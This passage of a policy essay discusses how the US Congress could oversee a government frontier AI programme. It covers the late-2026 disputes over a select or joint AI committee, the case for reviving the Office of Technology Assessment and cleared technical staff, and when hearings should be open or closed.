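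Managers may stop listening to an oversight committee that doesn't control their funding. Congress could require the appropriations committees to reply in writing to each of the oversight committee's serious findings before approving the next year's funds. It could also limit the oversight committee's members to six years, with a third of the seats changing every two years. The committee would lose some expertise as members left just after learning the subject, so it would need permanent staff. Staff can become advocates too, as the history of the hydrogen bomb suggests, but a chair can dismiss them.

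Either chamber can create its own committee by resolution, and the two together can create a joint one, without the president's approval. But a resolution can't impose a legal duty on an agency. When the Senate created its intelligence committee by resolution in 1976, it could only declare that agencies should keep the committee fully informed. Congress didn't make this a legal duty until 1980. Without a similar law, an AI committee would have subpoenas and the threat of withholding money, much like any other committee. To get the rights the old atomic committee had, it would need a bill that President Trump signed or that two-thirds of each chamber passed over his veto.

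### The dispute after the November 2026 elections

Legislators were asking for an AI committee well before the elections. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had led a House task force on AI, told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for a House select committee, a committee that a chamber sets up for a particular subject. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan one on 9 September 2026. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján also called for one on 24 September. Luján wanted it to hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the other committees without displacing them. He argued that task forces and caucuses had educated members but couldn't replace a lasting institution able to conduct "sustained oversight".

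After the elections gave Democrats both chambers, the choice of committee became an issue in the contest to lead the party in the Senate. On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to propose a select committee that would complement the existing ones. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also wants a joint committee. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents the committee as a response to the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

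Leaders of committees that would lose influence are less keen. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the health and labour committee, didn't endorse the idea either. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. But Lau and colleagues relay a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

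Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. The vote was 38 to 12, according to three unnamed people cited in WPXI's *The Latest*. Van Hollen, who lost, was the candidate who had committed himself to a joint committee, while Schumer hadn't said where he stood. Three days after the vote, legislators still hadn't decided whether to create a new Senate committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

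The House could decide soon, because it adopts its rules package when the new Congress meets on 3 January. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that the package, which a simple majority can pass, will include the choices about select committees. A decision may be harder in the Senate, where opponents can usually delay a resolution until 60 senators vote to end debate, and the Democrats will have 56 seats.

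The objections to a new committee are stronger for legislation than for oversight. A new committee that wrote bills would have to negotiate with every chair whose subject it touched, and this could slow down bills that are nearly ready. Hindustan Times noted in September that earlier working groups and committees on AI had failed to get bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. These are weak reasons to oppose a committee that only does oversight. The Truman Committee was useful because it found faults and published them, which didn't require passing a bill.

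The 2026 proposals are mainly about writing law for private companies. Hickenlooper wants rules on outside testing and perhaps a ban on AI that improves itself, and his letter doesn't mention access to secret records. Luján's letter left the committee's membership and detailed jurisdiction open. Van Hollen would have the joint committee develop legislation and would leave critical oversight of the AI sector to existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). This is sensible for regulating companies, but for an emergency programme it would leave oversight largely as fragmented as it is now.

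Writing AI law and overseeing a state programme also call for different committees. A committee writing AI law should hear from companies, workers and independent scientists, mostly in public, and doesn't need secret information. A committee overseeing a state programme needs clearances, a secure room and the right to read test logs, and its members will spend much of their time on dull records. If one committee did both, its members would probably neglect the logs to work on urgent bills. It would also repeat the atomic committee's mistake of asking the people who designed a programme to judge it.

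Whichever committee oversees the programme will need support from both parties. Hickenlooper wrote that his committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That may persuade Democrats, but it is an awkward founding purpose for a committee whose warnings Republicans would have to believe. Truman stepped down from his committee partly because he feared his own campaign would damage its reputation for fairness.

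Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission from government and private life to work out what the government's role should be. She points to the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. A commission could design the permanent committee well, because its members would have no jurisdiction to defend. But it would be a poor substitute for that committee, because it would disband after reporting while the programme continued.

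### Technical staff

Members of any committee will need people who can tell them whether an engineer's answer makes sense. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain scientific questions to both chambers, under a board with equal numbers from each party. The office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million when a new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money. Critics thought it slow, and some considered it biased towards Democrats.

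The Office of Technology Assessment's work on President Reagan's missile defence programme is the closest precedent for a frontier AI project. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office which judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but outside experts reviewed it at the office's request and supported Carter, so the office did not withdraw it. In 1988 the office warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically in the first real attack, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Testers of AI models have a similar problem today. The Pentagon kept some chapters of the 1988 report secret, but the main warning reached the public.

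Congress has since rebuilt part of this capacity elsewhere. GAO carried out its first trial technology assessment in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also explains technical subjects to members, though it mostly works from other people's research. GAO has an advantage over the old office because it can examine both a programme's technology and its accounts, but it has been losing the specialists it would need.

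*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, and Van Hollen's plan would do so. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. This seems worth doing, since $22 million is small compared with the cost of a frontier programme. However, the office's full studies often took more than a year, which is too slow for an AI programme.

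A committee watching the programme would therefore also need cleared technical staff of its own. Hiring ten people at $400,000 each, including security arrangements, would cost $4 million a year. Recruiting them would be the difficult part, because AI companies pay far more. Congress could borrow specialists from universities and testing organisations for a year or two, as Truman borrowed investigators, but it should avoid people who hope to join the programme's contractors next.

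### Open and closed hearings

In 2023 Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives and others spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could check the executives' claims, and that the Senate never released a full record. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigned against the format at the time. The senators' eventual report called for at least $32 billion in spending over three years and, in Hickok and Rotenberg's view, included little on safeguards.

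They also blame the closed meetings for the later failure of several AI bills. This is possible but hard to show, because Congress has failed to pass many bills after public hearings, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The complaint about the missing record is stronger, because if an executive told senators in 2023 that a danger was remote, nobody outside the meetings can now compare that claim with what happened.

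A committee can avoid such a gap by publishing a transcript after a closed session. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the House a transcribed interview in early December. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, called the interview "critical" but said it shouldn't replace a public hearing. Huang also appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee that week. AP reported that the two sessions did little to ease legislators' concerns, so holding a session in public evidently doesn't guarantee satisfying answers.

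Some hearings on an emergency programme would have to be closed. An engineer can't safely explain in public how a model got past its safeguards until the weakness is fixed. Witnesses may also be franker in private, and members have less reason to make speeches. But managers may ask for a closed session whenever the facts are embarrassing, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its reactor report.

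The atomic committee also set a better example in 1957, when one of its subcommittees held public hearings on fallout from bomb tests. Independent scientists disputed the government's assurances there without revealing how the bombs worked. An AI committee could likewise hold public hearings on total costs, delays and the number of serious failures, then meet in private to discuss how the failures happened. It should keep a transcript of every closed session and publish it after a fixed period, such as two years, leaving out a passage only if the programme can justify withholding that passage. The committee itself should vote on whether to close a hearing, after listening to the programme's reasons.
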